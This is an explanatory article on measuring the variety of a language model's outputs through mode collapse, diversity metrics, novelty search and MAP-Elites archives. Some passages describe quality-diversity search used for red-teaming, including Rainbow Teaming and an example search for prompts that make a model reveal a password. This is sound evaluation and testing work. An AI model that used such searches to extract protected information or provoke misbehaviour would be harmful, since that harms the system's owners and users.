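# Measuring the range of an AI model's behaviour beyond its best-scoring outputs

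## Why a best score does not show a model's range

A large language model produces text piece by piece. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), draws one token, and repeats the step with the lengthened text. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

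For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and the answer a user reads is one draw from it. Measuring the model's range means finding out which kinds of output the distribution contains, and how common and how good each kind is. The two main methods are quality-diversity search and clustering. Quality-diversity search, of which MAP-Elites is the best-known algorithm, looks for outputs that differ in kind and keeps the best example found of each. Clustering groups outputs into kinds after they have been sampled.

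Most evaluations attempt neither. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% of them scored models on a single or best output. Ordinary use can also hide a model's range. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historic figure, and most of the figures were named Elara, a pattern nobody would notice from one biography. One researcher they interviewed had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to see the rarer outputs.

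### Two models with identical scores

Suppose two models respond to the prompt "Suggest one way to cut a household's heating bill" 100 times each, and a grader scores every response from 0 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the thermostat | 100 | 40 |
| Seal the draughts | 0 | 30 |
| Insulate the loft | 0 | 20 |
| Service the boiler | 0 | 10 |
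| **Average score** | 8 | 8 |
| **Best score** | 9 | 9 |

Within every kind, a tenth of the answers score 9, a tenth score 7 and the rest score 8, so each model has ten 9s, eighty 8s and ten 7s. The models therefore have the same best score, median and spread. But a user who asks model A again gets the same advice, while two independent answers from model B differ in kind with probability $1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.7$.

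The algebra behind this is short. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write the average score as

$$J = \sum_{o} p(o)\, r(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $r(o)$ its score. Move a little probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome $a$ to outcome $b$ and $J$ changes by $\varepsilon\,(r(b) - r(a))$, which is zero when the two score equally. Model B could slide all the way to model A by such steps and $J$ would never move. The best score is even less sensitive, since it stays put as long as one top-scoring answer turns up in the sample.

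Scores of single outputs cannot reveal mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few kinds when many acceptable kinds exist. Bajaj (2026) explains in *Evaluation Blindness*, a single-author preprint, that the collapsed outputs are good on the dimensions the metric covers. Collapse makes the outputs more alike, and grading them one at a time does not measure how they differ from one another. The average score can change if the remaining kinds score higher or lower than the lost ones, but the evaluator then sees only a change in quality, with no sign of lost variety.

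In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) simulated a case in which accuracy stayed at 0.86–0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Pandey drew five batches of 100 outputs from 20 categories, then 8, then 3, and held accuracy flat by design. Bajaj cites the case as empirical, but it only illustrates the arithmetic of the table above and does not show how often real systems behave that way.

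Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Two versions both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the correct answers of one were twice as diverse as those of the other. This difference affected how much accuracy improved when the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem and took the most frequent one. Accuracy rose by 15% for the more diverse version and by 7% for the other.

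### Best, often, and can be brought to do

People who ask what a model does may want to know how good its best output is, how often it produces a given kind of output in ordinary use, or whether any prompt or number of retries will make it produce that kind at all. These questions can have very different answers.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that every model version they tested got at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 94–97% of problems. On a single attempt, the version without later training stages solved 56% and one of the fully trained versions solved 93%, so the 16-attempt scores barely reflect how much more often the trained version answers correctly. The ranking can also reverse with more attempts. On the programming test HumanEval, one trained version scored lower than another on one attempt (81.2 against 87.7) but higher on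 sixteen (98.2 against 95.7). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning on checkable answers often improves single-attempt accuracy but worsens multi-attempt success.

Besides retrying, Zhang and colleagues asked models for a different answer while leaving the earlier answers in the conversation, and this could increase variety. Similar answers from retrying alone are therefore weak evidence that the model cannot produce others.

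A small sample can also miss rare outputs. If a model produces some kind of output once in a thousand answers, 100 independent samples will include no examples of it about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). A search that steers towards unusual outputs may find one quickly, but that shows only that the model can produce it. Estimating how often ordinary users would see such outputs requires a separate sample of answers to ordinary prompts.

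### Repeated answers and many prompts

"Range" can also mean variety among repeated answers to one prompt or variety across answers to many prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define both. Take $N$ prompts, sample a set $O_i$ of $K$ outputs for each, and let $D$ be any measure of how varied a set is. Then

$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

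$$\text{across-input diversity} = D\big(\{\text{first output of each } O_i\}\big)$$

The study used 500 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. Diversity among a model's outputs for one prompt (per-input diversity) and diversity across prompts can vary independently. A model with one fixed, well-fitted answer to each prompt has no per-input diversity, yet its answers to 500 different prompts may be as varied as the prompts. A model that picks at random from the same ten anecdotes, whatever the user asks, shows fair variety on any one prompt and hardly more across all 500.

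Across-input diversity also depends on the prompts, since varied questions need varied answers. Two models' diversity figures are comparable only when measured on the same prompt set.

How much a model's outputs vary for the same input matters even to someone who only wants to compare prompts or models, because this variation determines how large a difference chance alone would produce. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another.

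### Saying which differences count

The heating example rests on the assumption that sealing draughts and lowering the thermostat are different kinds of answer, while two phrasings of the thermostat advice are the same kind. A *descriptor* is a rule for making such distinctions by assigning an input, an output or a whole episode to a category or to a point in a space. A *behaviour* is a kind of output or conduct that a stated descriptor separates from other kinds.

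Text has no obvious descriptor. Another of the interviewees had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. These stories are varied if the descriptor is plot, but all alike if it is names. Zhang and colleagues favour plot. They count two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new names counts as a repeat. The choice is easier when answers can be checked. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the final answer as the descriptor, so two solutions that both end in 12 count as one, even if the working differs.

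A *quality score* is a number that measures how well an item meets the aim of the exercise. For heating advice, the score might be usefulness on a scale from 0 to 10, and for a maths problem it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a search for failures, the score is severity, so the "best" item is the most severe failure found.

Many descriptors are based on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a separate model computes from a text so that similar texts have embeddings close together. The embeddings of "Turn the heating down" and "lower the thermostat" should be close to each other and far from that of a limerick.

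*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For example, it is 0.6 for the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Kirk and colleagues calculate one of their diversity measures by averaging the similarity over pairs of outputs in a set and subtracting the result from 1.

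*Clustering* groups items by how close they are, without a list of categories fixed beforehand. It might sort model B's 100 answers into the four kinds in the table, or into five if it separates "set a timer" from "choose a lower temperature". The number of clusters therefore depends on how close two items must be to share a group.

A *judge model* is a language model that scores, compares or sorts outputs in place of a person. Kirk and colleagues showed GPT-4 a prompt, a reference answer and a model's answer, and asked it which of the two answers was better. Bajaj notes that a judge can partly expose mode collapse if its instructions ask about diversity, which in practice requires showing it several outputs at once.

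### Variety without quality

A diversity figure is almost impossible to interpret without a quality figure, because bad output can be very varied. Strings of random letters are about as varied as text can get. A maths problem with one right answer has endless wrong ones, so a worse model can easily look more diverse.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call utility. They imagine a user who reads answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$. The $i$-th answer earns its quality $u_i$ (from 1 to 10) if its kind is new and nothing if it repeats an earlier kind. Later answers weigh less, because the user is less likely to reach them. With $n_i = 1$ for a new kind and $n_i = 0$ for a repeat, the utility of $k$ answers is a weighted average:

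$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

If a model gives ten answers that all repeat one good idea of quality 8, only the first counts and utility is about 1.8. If the ten answers are all different but poor, at quality 2, utility is 2.0, so opposite faults give nearly the same score. A similar pattern appeared in tests on models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave on average 1.85 distinct kinds of answer in ten and scored 2.73 for utility. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, gave 6.74 kinds, the most of the twenty models tested, and scored 2.81. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 kinds. The combined score is useful for ranking, but readers also need the count of distinct kinds to see what went wrong.

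The alternative is to filter outputs for quality first and then measure their diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* calls diversity among the outputs that meet a quality threshold "effective semantic diversity". Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones, to separate the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones. The results varied widely by task. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the diversity lost in later training was also missing among the correct outputs. On HumanEval the figure was under 10%, so most of the lost diversity was among incorrect programs, which few users would want.

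### What a map of behaviour is for

A map of a model's behaviour lists the kinds of output found, with a frequency or a quality score for each. Its most direct use is detecting mode collapse. If model B turned into model A between two releases, the average would stay at 8, but three rows of the map would become empty. Mode collapse is worth checking for after training because *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common training settings can themselves target a concentrated distribution, even when the answers earn equal reward.

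Maps of failures are useful for comparing versions of a model. A model that scores 75% on a benchmark may fail the other 25% at random or in one systematic way, and you can't tell which from the score, as *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports 1,244 explained failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) across 347 generated test environments, and 536 descriptions of how the agents failed, such as planning an action without executing it. In the same agent software, the number of distinct failure groups fell from 35 for GLM-5 to 6 for GLM-5.2, another release of the same model. This may be a large improvement, but the number of groups doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that failed just as often, always in the same few ways, would also have a low count.

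Clustering can also reveal types of failure that nobody had listed. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on long bioinformatics analyses, sorted failed attempts into predefined failure types and separately clustered descriptions of what had gone wrong. The clustering produced 12 further failure types, which covered 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the remaining 58% failed in one-off ways that were too rare to form a cluster.

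## How quality-diversity search fills a map of behaviours

Quality-diversity search can find kinds of items that are missing from a collection, whereas clustering can only sort the items already in it. An item can be anything a program can alter and score, such as a robot's body plan, a piece of code or a prompt for a language model.

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programs improve candidate solutions by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. Many of the early experiments used simulated robots, where it is easier to see how the method works than in language models.

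### Novelty instead of an objective

Evolutionary methods usually rank candidates by an objective, a number that measures how close each one is to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that this ranking can steer a search into dead ends, because the steps that lead to a solution may not look like progress. They call such problems deceptive. One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

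Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the objective and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike the candidates before it. The descriptor turns each candidate's behaviour into a point, and the novelty score of a candidate $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour and $d$ is a distance between descriptor points. Suppose the descriptor is a position on a line, $k$ is 2, and earlier candidates ended at 1, 2 and 3. A new candidate at 2.5 is 0.5 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. A new candidate at 9 is 6 and 7 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 6.5, and the search breeds from it regardless of how well it performs the task. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent record of behaviours that were novel when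 they first appeared. Without the record, the population could drift back to earlier behaviours and be scored as novel again.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated maze robot controlled by a small neural network. The objective-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal in a straight line, so a robot that stopped in a dead end beside the goal scored well. Novelty search used the robot's final position as the descriptor and gave no credit for being near the goal. On the harder of two mazes, the objective-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. On the easier maze, objective-based search and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials (an average of 18,274, against 56,334).

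Once a few robots have stopped in a dead end, the next robot to stop there scores almost nothing for novelty, so the search no longer favours that dead end. The same thing happens when a two-legged robot learns to walk. At first it scores well by falling over in new ways, but once the easy ways to fall run out, it has to stay upright to do something new. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking.

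Novelty search depends on having a limited number of ways to be different. With two of the maze's outer walls removed, robots could wander off into empty space, where every stopping place was new and reaching it took no skill at getting round walls. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and the objective-based search in 2. Text is more like the open maze, because there is always another string of words that nobody has written. A pure search for novelty in a language model's outputs could therefore collect a lot of gibberish.

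In the maze, the coarseness of the descriptor mattered less than which positions it grouped together. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all positions in a square as the same behaviour. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently with a two-by-two grid, and the worst grid, four by four, made it about three times slower. But when they used distance from the goal as the descriptor, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That descriptor treats robots at equal distances on opposite sides of the goal as identical, so a robot in a dead end can make a robot on the right path look like a repeat.

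### How local competition brought quality back

In the maze, new positions eventually include the goal, but many interesting descriptors have no such link to quality. In a second paper, *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) bred virtual creatures for their ability to move about. A search for new body shapes, such as new combinations of height and mass, could collect every size of creature without finding one that moves.

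If the search also rewards speed, using a single ranking for all creatures favours whichever body is easiest to make fast. A cheetah's build suits running better than an ant's, so an excellent ant loses to a mediocre cheetah and ants drop out of the search. Lehman and Stanley instead used *local competition*, in which each creature competes only with the creatures most similar to it in shape. Single runs with local competition found a wider variety of working bodies than runs with one global ranking. However, their fastest creatures were slower, because the population had a fixed size and exploring new kinds of body left less effort for improving the old ones.

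*Quality Diversity* (2016) defines the goal of this family of methods as covering every region of the descriptor space and finding the best possible item in each, including regions where even the best item is poor. All regions count equally, so an evaluator who thinks some kinds of model behaviour matter more than others has to add that judgement separately.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbour calculations with a grid. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the user chooses the dimensions of the descriptor and cuts each one into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a *cell*, and the search treats items in the same cell as the same kind. The search builds up a collection called the *archive*, which holds at most one item per cell. This item, the *elite*, is the best-scoring one found there so far.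 A grid is impractical for descriptors with many dimensions and for some that a model learns from data, so these need other ways of dividing the space.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. **Initialise.** Generate a batch of random items, score them, and put each one in its cell. If several fall in the same cell, keep the best.
2. **Select a parent.** Pick one of the elites at random, each with the same chance.
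3. **Vary it.** Make a changed copy of the parent. The procedure that makes the change is the *variation operator*. For a robot it might alter a few numbers in the design. For a prompt it is often a language model with instructions to rewrite the text, as in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a model misbehave.
4. **Evaluate the copy.** Run the new item and compute its quality score and its descriptor. If the item is a prompt, this means sending it to the *target model*, the model under study, and scoring the reply.
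5. **Insert or replace.** Put the new item in its cell if the cell is empty or if the new item beats the elite already there. Otherwise discard it.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. If $x'$ is the new item, $f$ the quality score, $c$ the cell that the descriptor assigns to $x'$, and $A(c)$ the elite in that cell, the rule in step 5 is

$$A(c) \leftarrow \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } A(c) \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f(A(c)) \\ A(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

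The inequality is strict, so a newcomer that only ties with the elite does not replace it. A newcomer can land in a different cell from its parent. If a rewritten prompt about medicine draws a reply about law, the rewritten prompt competes with the elite in the law cell.

In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, a survey of the field, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody knows an item's descriptor before evaluating it. A separate search for each cell would have to discard every item that landed in another cell, while MAP-Elites can keep those items. According to the survey, the central hypothesis of quality-diversity search is that finding good items for all the cells together should be faster than searching the cells one by one.

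Mouret and Clune found some support for this idea. They evolved small neural networks for a visual recognition task on a grid of 512 by 512 cells and traced the ancestry of four of the final elites. Most elites had parents fairly close by on the grid, but the full lines of descent passed through distant regions, so good networks of one kind had served as stepping stones to good networks of another. On this task, MAP-Elites also found better individual networks than an evolutionary search that selected only for performance.

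The results for simulated soft robots were more mixed. The grid's two dimensions were the share of a robot's body made of stiff material and the share of the available space the body filled. The quality score was the distance covered in ten seconds. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than two rival methods did with the same number of evaluations. However, its single best robot was not significantly better than theirs, and the robots in its filled cells fell further short of the best known robot for their cell. Mouret and Clune attributed this to MAP-Elites having to divide its evaluations among far more cells. They called all their data preliminary, and only five to eight of the ten runs per method had finished when they wrote.

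Their map also had a thin strip of surprisingly fast robots, all upright sheets one block thick, whose speed came from a quirk of the simulator. An isolated patch of high scores on a language model's map deserves similar suspicion because it may come from a flaw in the judge model.

### Coverage and the QD-score

Two numbers usually summarise an archive. *Coverage* is the share of its cells that hold an elite. The *QD-score*, which *Quality Diversity* introduced, is the sum of the quality scores of all the elites:

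$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of filled cells}}{\text{number of cells}} \qquad\qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{\text{filled } c} f(A(c))$$

Take the request for heating advice again, and suppose that the descriptor sorts each suggestion by cost and by the work it takes. A judge scores its usefulness from 0 to 1. After some searching, the archive looks like this (the numbers are invented):

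| | A few minutes | A day's work | Needs a tradesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free** | Lower the thermostat: 0.9 | Move furniture off the radiators: 0.4 | empty |
| **Under £100** | Put foil behind the radiators: 0.6 | Seal the draughts: 0.7 | Service the boiler: 0.2 |
| **Over £100** | empty | empty | empty |

Five of the nine cells are filled, so coverage is 5/9, or about 56%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.8.

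The search now produces a suggestion to sew thick curtains from old blankets. It is free, takes a day and scores 0.5, so it replaces the advice about furniture. Coverage stays at 5/9 and the QD-score rises by 0.1 to 2.9.

The next suggestion is to buy an electric fireplace, which takes a few minutes and costs more than £100. It scores only 0.1 because it will probably raise the bill, but its cell is empty, so it goes in. Coverage rises to 6/9, about 67%, and the QD-score rises to 3.0. The best score in the archive is still 0.9, as it was before both changes.

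Both new suggestions added 0.1 to the QD-score, although one improved on an existing kind of advice and the other was a bad idea of a new kind. The bad idea raised coverage as much as a good one would have. A QD-score of 3.0 could come from three perfect suggestions and six empty cells, or from nine suggestions that each score a third. Readers therefore need to see coverage next to the QD-score, and preferably the grid itself.

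Neither number can be compared across different grids. Splitting every cell into four would raise the highest possible QD-score from 9 to 36, and six elites that filled 67% of the old grid would fill only 17% of the new one. If quality can be negative, filling an empty cell may lower the QD-score.

### What the finished map leaves out

The archive keeps only the best item in each cell, so it doesn't record how often the model gives each kind of answer. A model that suggests the thermostat in 99 answers out of 100 and a model that spreads its answers evenly could end up with the same nine cells and the same scores. Counting how many items landed in each cell during the search would not fix this, because the search makes new items by varying those it has already found. The counts would reflect which items the search selected as parents rather than what the model does for ordinary users.

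The elites are also unrepresentative of their cells. If a hundred suggestions fall in the "under £100, a day's work" cell, the archive keeps only the most useful one, and the typical suggestion may be much worse. In a search for failures, a cell full of severe failures looks the same in the archive as a cell with one severe failure and many trivial ones.

Empty cells are harder to interpret than filled ones. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may be empty because nothing can fill it, as with a robot whose height and weight are physically impossible together, or because the search failed to find something that could. In the heating grid, a government grant might pay for someone to insulate the loft, which would fill the cell for advice that costs nothing to follow but needs a tradesperson. A longer search could well have found this example, even though the combination looks impossible at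 first.

For text, a third explanation for an empty cell is that the descriptor put the item in the wrong place. The model may have suggested the grant, and the judge may have filed it under "over £100" because loft insulation usually costs that much. A larger search budget will not fill the cell if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Someone has to read outputs from the neighbouring cells to notice the error. Misclassification can also fill a cell that ought to be empty, so a high coverage figure needs the same check.

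An evaluator can test whether a search missed an empty cell by trying to write an item for it by hand, or by running the search again from other starting points. If either attempt fills the cell, the behaviour is possible and the first search missed it. Repeated failures do not prove that the behaviour is impossible, but a good reason, such as a physical law or a contradiction in the cell's definition, may convince an evaluator without any search.

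The explanations affect how to calculate coverage. Mouret and Clune wanted to divide by the number of cells that can be filled, so that a search would not be penalised for leaving impossible cells empty. They did not know that number, so they used the number of cells that any run of any method in the comparison had filled. If all the searches run on the heating grid had filled seven different cells between them, the first archive's coverage would be 5/7, or 71%, instead of 56%. Adding a new method to the comparison can therefore lower the other methods' coverage. Other studies divide by all the cells in the grid, so their figures are not comparable with Mouret and Clune's.

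### Lucky elites

The replacement rule relies on each item having a single quality score. But a language model's replies are sampled at random, so the same prompt can score 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next. A judge model can add more noise by giving the same reply different scores. Because an archive keeps the highest scores, it accumulates items that scored well by chance.

Suppose a search is looking for prompts that make a model reveal a password. A prompt scores 1 if the model reveals it and 0 if not, and the search tries each prompt once. Twenty weak prompts land in the same cell, and each works one time in ten. The chance that at least one of them scores 1 is

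$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

so the cell will most likely record a perfect score for a prompt that usually fails. The entry is then permanent. A much better prompt that works nine times out of ten can score no higher than 1, and a tie does not replace the elite. The archive keeps the weak prompt and discards the strong one.

The standard remedy is to evaluate every item several times and use the average. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of the average over $m$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With $p = 0.1$, this standard deviation falls from 0.3 for one trial to about 0.09 for ten. The chance that any of the twenty weak prompts averages 0.5 or more over ten trials is about 3%, so the strong prompt will easily displace whichever weak prompt holds the cell.

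Running ten trials per prompt also costs ten times as much, which is expensive when each trial is a call to a large model. A search can save money by trying each new candidate once and repeating the trial only if the candidate would enter the archive. It can also retest the current elites from time to time and lower their scores if they do worse on the retest. For noisy problems, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also mention keeping more than one item per cell. A lucky candidate then does not immediately replace a better item.

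After any search, an evaluator should rerun every elite and calculate the QD-score from the new results. If the elites in a hundred filled cells all scored 1 on their first trial but average 0.3 on new ones, the QD-score should be 30, not 100. Rerunning the elites corrects the score but cannot recover good items that lucky ones replaced during the search.

Random replies make the descriptor noisy too. A prompt that gets legal advice 19 times out of 20 may get medical advice the one time the search evaluates it, and so become the elite of the medical cell. The cell correctly records that the model can respond to that prompt with medical advice, but anyone who reruns the prompt will probably get legal advice. Storing the reply with the prompt helps, as does reporting how often a rerun lands in the same cell.

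### Coverage depends on what writes the variations

A search can fill only the cells its variation operator can reach. In Mouret and Clune's neural-network experiment, random sampling covered less of the grid than MAP-Elites. They suggest that random designs may cluster in the middle of a map, so sampling would almost never reach a corner, while small changes to existing elites can spread outwards one cell at a time.

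When the operator is a language model, its biases shape the archive in the same way. If it tends to rewrite every prompt as a polite question, the cells that only a blunt command would fill may stay empty. The search is also much smaller. Each soft-robot run used about 1.4 million simulations, while a search with a language model may make a few hundred calls in a round, so an unlikely variation has little chance to turn up.

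Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, measured how much the choice of operator matters. Their items were programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer memory and try to crash their opponents while they keep running. The two dimensions of the grid were the share of memory a program touches and the product of its length and its average lifespan. A program's quality depended on how long it survived and how few others survived with it. The game places programs at random, so they set 20 rounds for each pairing to reduce the effect of a lucky start.

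The operator rewrote an elite in nine calls out of ten and wrote a new program from scratch in the other. The experiment had three conditions, with almost the same total number of calls in each. In the first, one language model ran a single search with 250 calls per round. In the second, four copies of the same model each ran a search with 62 calls per round. The third also had four searches with 62 calls each, but used four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). After every round, each of the parallel searches sent its best program to the others, where the program joined the opponents and entered the archive if its cell was empty. At the end, Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four archives and kept the best program in each cell.

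| Condition | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Mixing the models raised coverage by 28% and the QD-score by 124% compared with the single search. Running four searches with the same model did not increase coverage, so Donaghy and Rastogi conclude that the gain comes from the variety of models and not merely from searching in parallel.

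The QD-scores only weakly support this. Dividing them by coverage gives a rough measure of the average quality per filled cell, which was more than 50% higher for the same-model searches than for the single search, with the same models and the same number of calls. The scoring rule may explain much of the gap. A program's highest possible score equals the number of programs in the battle, and the parallel searches kept adding one another's programs to their battles. Donaghy and Rastogi do not describe rescoring all the archives against a common set of opponents, so the QD-scores may not be on the same scale. Their reported results are also inconsistent, since the table gives the mixture the highest final QD-score but the graph's caption gives it to the same-model searches.

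Coverage is less vulnerable to this problem but can still be affected, because a program's lifespan also depends on its opponents. A larger concern is that the 59.0% is a single figure for four different models. If one of them had covered 80% of the grid when searching with copies of itself, choosing that model could have achieved everything the mixture did. Donaghy and Rastogi don't report coverage for individual models or say how many runs they averaged.

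Different models do seem to fill different parts of the grid, and the programs that the searches exchanged give more direct evidence of this. For three of the models, 9% to 14% of the programs that a search received from a copy of the same model belonged in a cell it had left empty. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 35%. When the programs came from other models, it was 42% to 48% for all four. For every model, the best programs from the mixed searches also did better than those from the same-model searches against a fixed set of programs written by people, but the lead was sometimes small. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they won or drew 85% of these matches, compared with 82.5% for the same-model searches, with a spread of about ten percentage points between runs.

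Donaghy and Rastogi tested only Core War, and they say the result needs checking elsewhere. It illustrates a problem with any search in which one language model writes prompts for another. An empty cell might reflect a gap in the target model's behaviour or a gap in the range of prompts the other model writes. Repeating the search with a different prompt-writing model, but the same target, grid and budget, is a practical way to tell. If the second search fills cells that the first left empty, the target model was already capable of those behaviours during the first search.

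## Where descriptors come from

If a descriptor doesn't capture a difference between items, no archive built with it will show that difference, whichever model generates the variations. Researchers mainly get descriptors by choosing features by hand, training a program to compress raw recordings, asking people which items are alike, or having a language model assign categories. Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, where researchers can check a descriptor against a calculated reference answer.

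### Features chosen by hand

To make a descriptor by hand, a researcher reduces a record of what an item did to a few numbers that seem important. For a six-legged robot, a common choice is six numbers, each giving the share of time one foot touches the ground. A robot that never puts its left front foot down gets a 0 for that foot. An archive sorted this way holds many different gaits, which helps if a leg breaks and the robot has to walk without it.

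Another common descriptor for the same robot is its position after three seconds. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, explain that final position suits navigation, because the archive then holds ways to reach many places. In their test, a simulated robot had to reach 50 targets by picking moves from an archive, and it needed the fewest moves with the archive sorted by final position. But when they sorted the same archive by foot contact, it held a narrower range of gaits than archives whose descriptors came from sensor data, because nothing in the search favoured finding two ways of walking to the same spot.

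Hand-chosen features are easy to interpret. If the cell for robots that never use the left front foot is empty, someone can try to design a robot that fills it. But the researcher has to know in advance which differences matter. For example, an evaluator who sorts stories by plot will not find out that every boy is named Joe.

### Features learned without labels

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tried to do without hand-chosen features. Their algorithm, AURORA, takes in raw sensor data, such as a camera picture, and puts out a short list of numbers (ten by default) that serves as the descriptor. It gets these numbers from an *autoencoder*, a neural network with two halves. The encoder $E$ compresses the data $s$ into the short list, and the decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the data from the list. Training adjusts both halves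 to reduce the error

$$\lVert s - D(E(s)) \rVert^2$$

To rebuild a picture of a robot in a maze from only ten numbers, the network has to use those numbers for whatever differs between pictures, such as the robot's position. The walls are the same in every picture, so the decoder can store them in its weights.

AURORA searches with its current encoder, then retrains the encoder on the sensor data of everything in the archive and recalculates every descriptor. It retrains at rounds 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, with growing gaps because the archive changes fastest at the start. Since retraining moves all the descriptors, AURORA doesn't use a fixed grid. It normally admits an item if its descriptor is further than a threshold distance from its nearest neighbour's. The threshold rises when the archive grows beyond a target size and falls when the archive is too small.

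Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks and ran each version 20 times.

| Task | Raw data given to AURORA | Hand-chosen descriptor for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | Picture of the maze at the end (12,288 numbers) | Robot's final position |
| Six-legged robot | Picture from above at the end (12,288 numbers) | Robot's final position |
| Arm playing air hockey | Puck's position at 50 moments (100 numbers) | Puck's final position |

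When the behaviours AURORA found were sorted by the hand-chosen descriptor, they covered nearly as many final positions in all three tasks as those found by the same kind of search using that descriptor directly. Their quality was also close to that of the second search's results in the first two tasks, but lower in air hockey. On the six-legged robot, however, novelty search with the hand-chosen descriptor covered substantially more final positions than either.

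AURORA's archives contained variety that the hand-chosen descriptor did not measure. In air hockey, the pucks took more varied routes to the same place. When AURORA's descriptor had more than two numbers, the six-legged robots ended up tilted at a wider range of angles, and in some runs they learned to roll onto their backs.

The tests favoured AURORA in one respect, because the raw data always contained the information in the hand-chosen descriptor. A single picture taken from above the robot at the end shows where it ended up and how it is tilted, but not how it got there. People therefore still influence the descriptor by choosing what to record. Compression also preserves whatever varies most, whether or not anyone cares about it. If a language model's replies differed mainly in length, much of an autoencoder's short list of numbers would probably describe length.

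The learned space can also place similar behaviours far apart. In the maze, when the descriptor had only two numbers, this sometimes happened to robots that finished almost side by side. Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder from scratch on the same final archive and got a more orderly space, so they suspect that the repeated small updates to the original encoder caused the problem.

#### Favouring what a task needs

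In their 2022 paper, Grillotti and Cully extended AURORA to favour behaviours that are useful for a given task. The extension, RUDA, doesn't remove irrelevant features from the descriptor. It stretches distances around useful items so that more of their neighbours fit into the archive. Every ten rounds, a program tries to solve the task with the current archive, and RUDA puts the items it used into a list. For an item with descriptor $b$, the relevance $r$ is 1 divided by the mean distance from $b$ to its 15 nearest neighbours on that list. The distance from this item to another item with descriptor $b'$ then becomes

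$$d(b, b') = r\,\lVert b - b' \rVert$$

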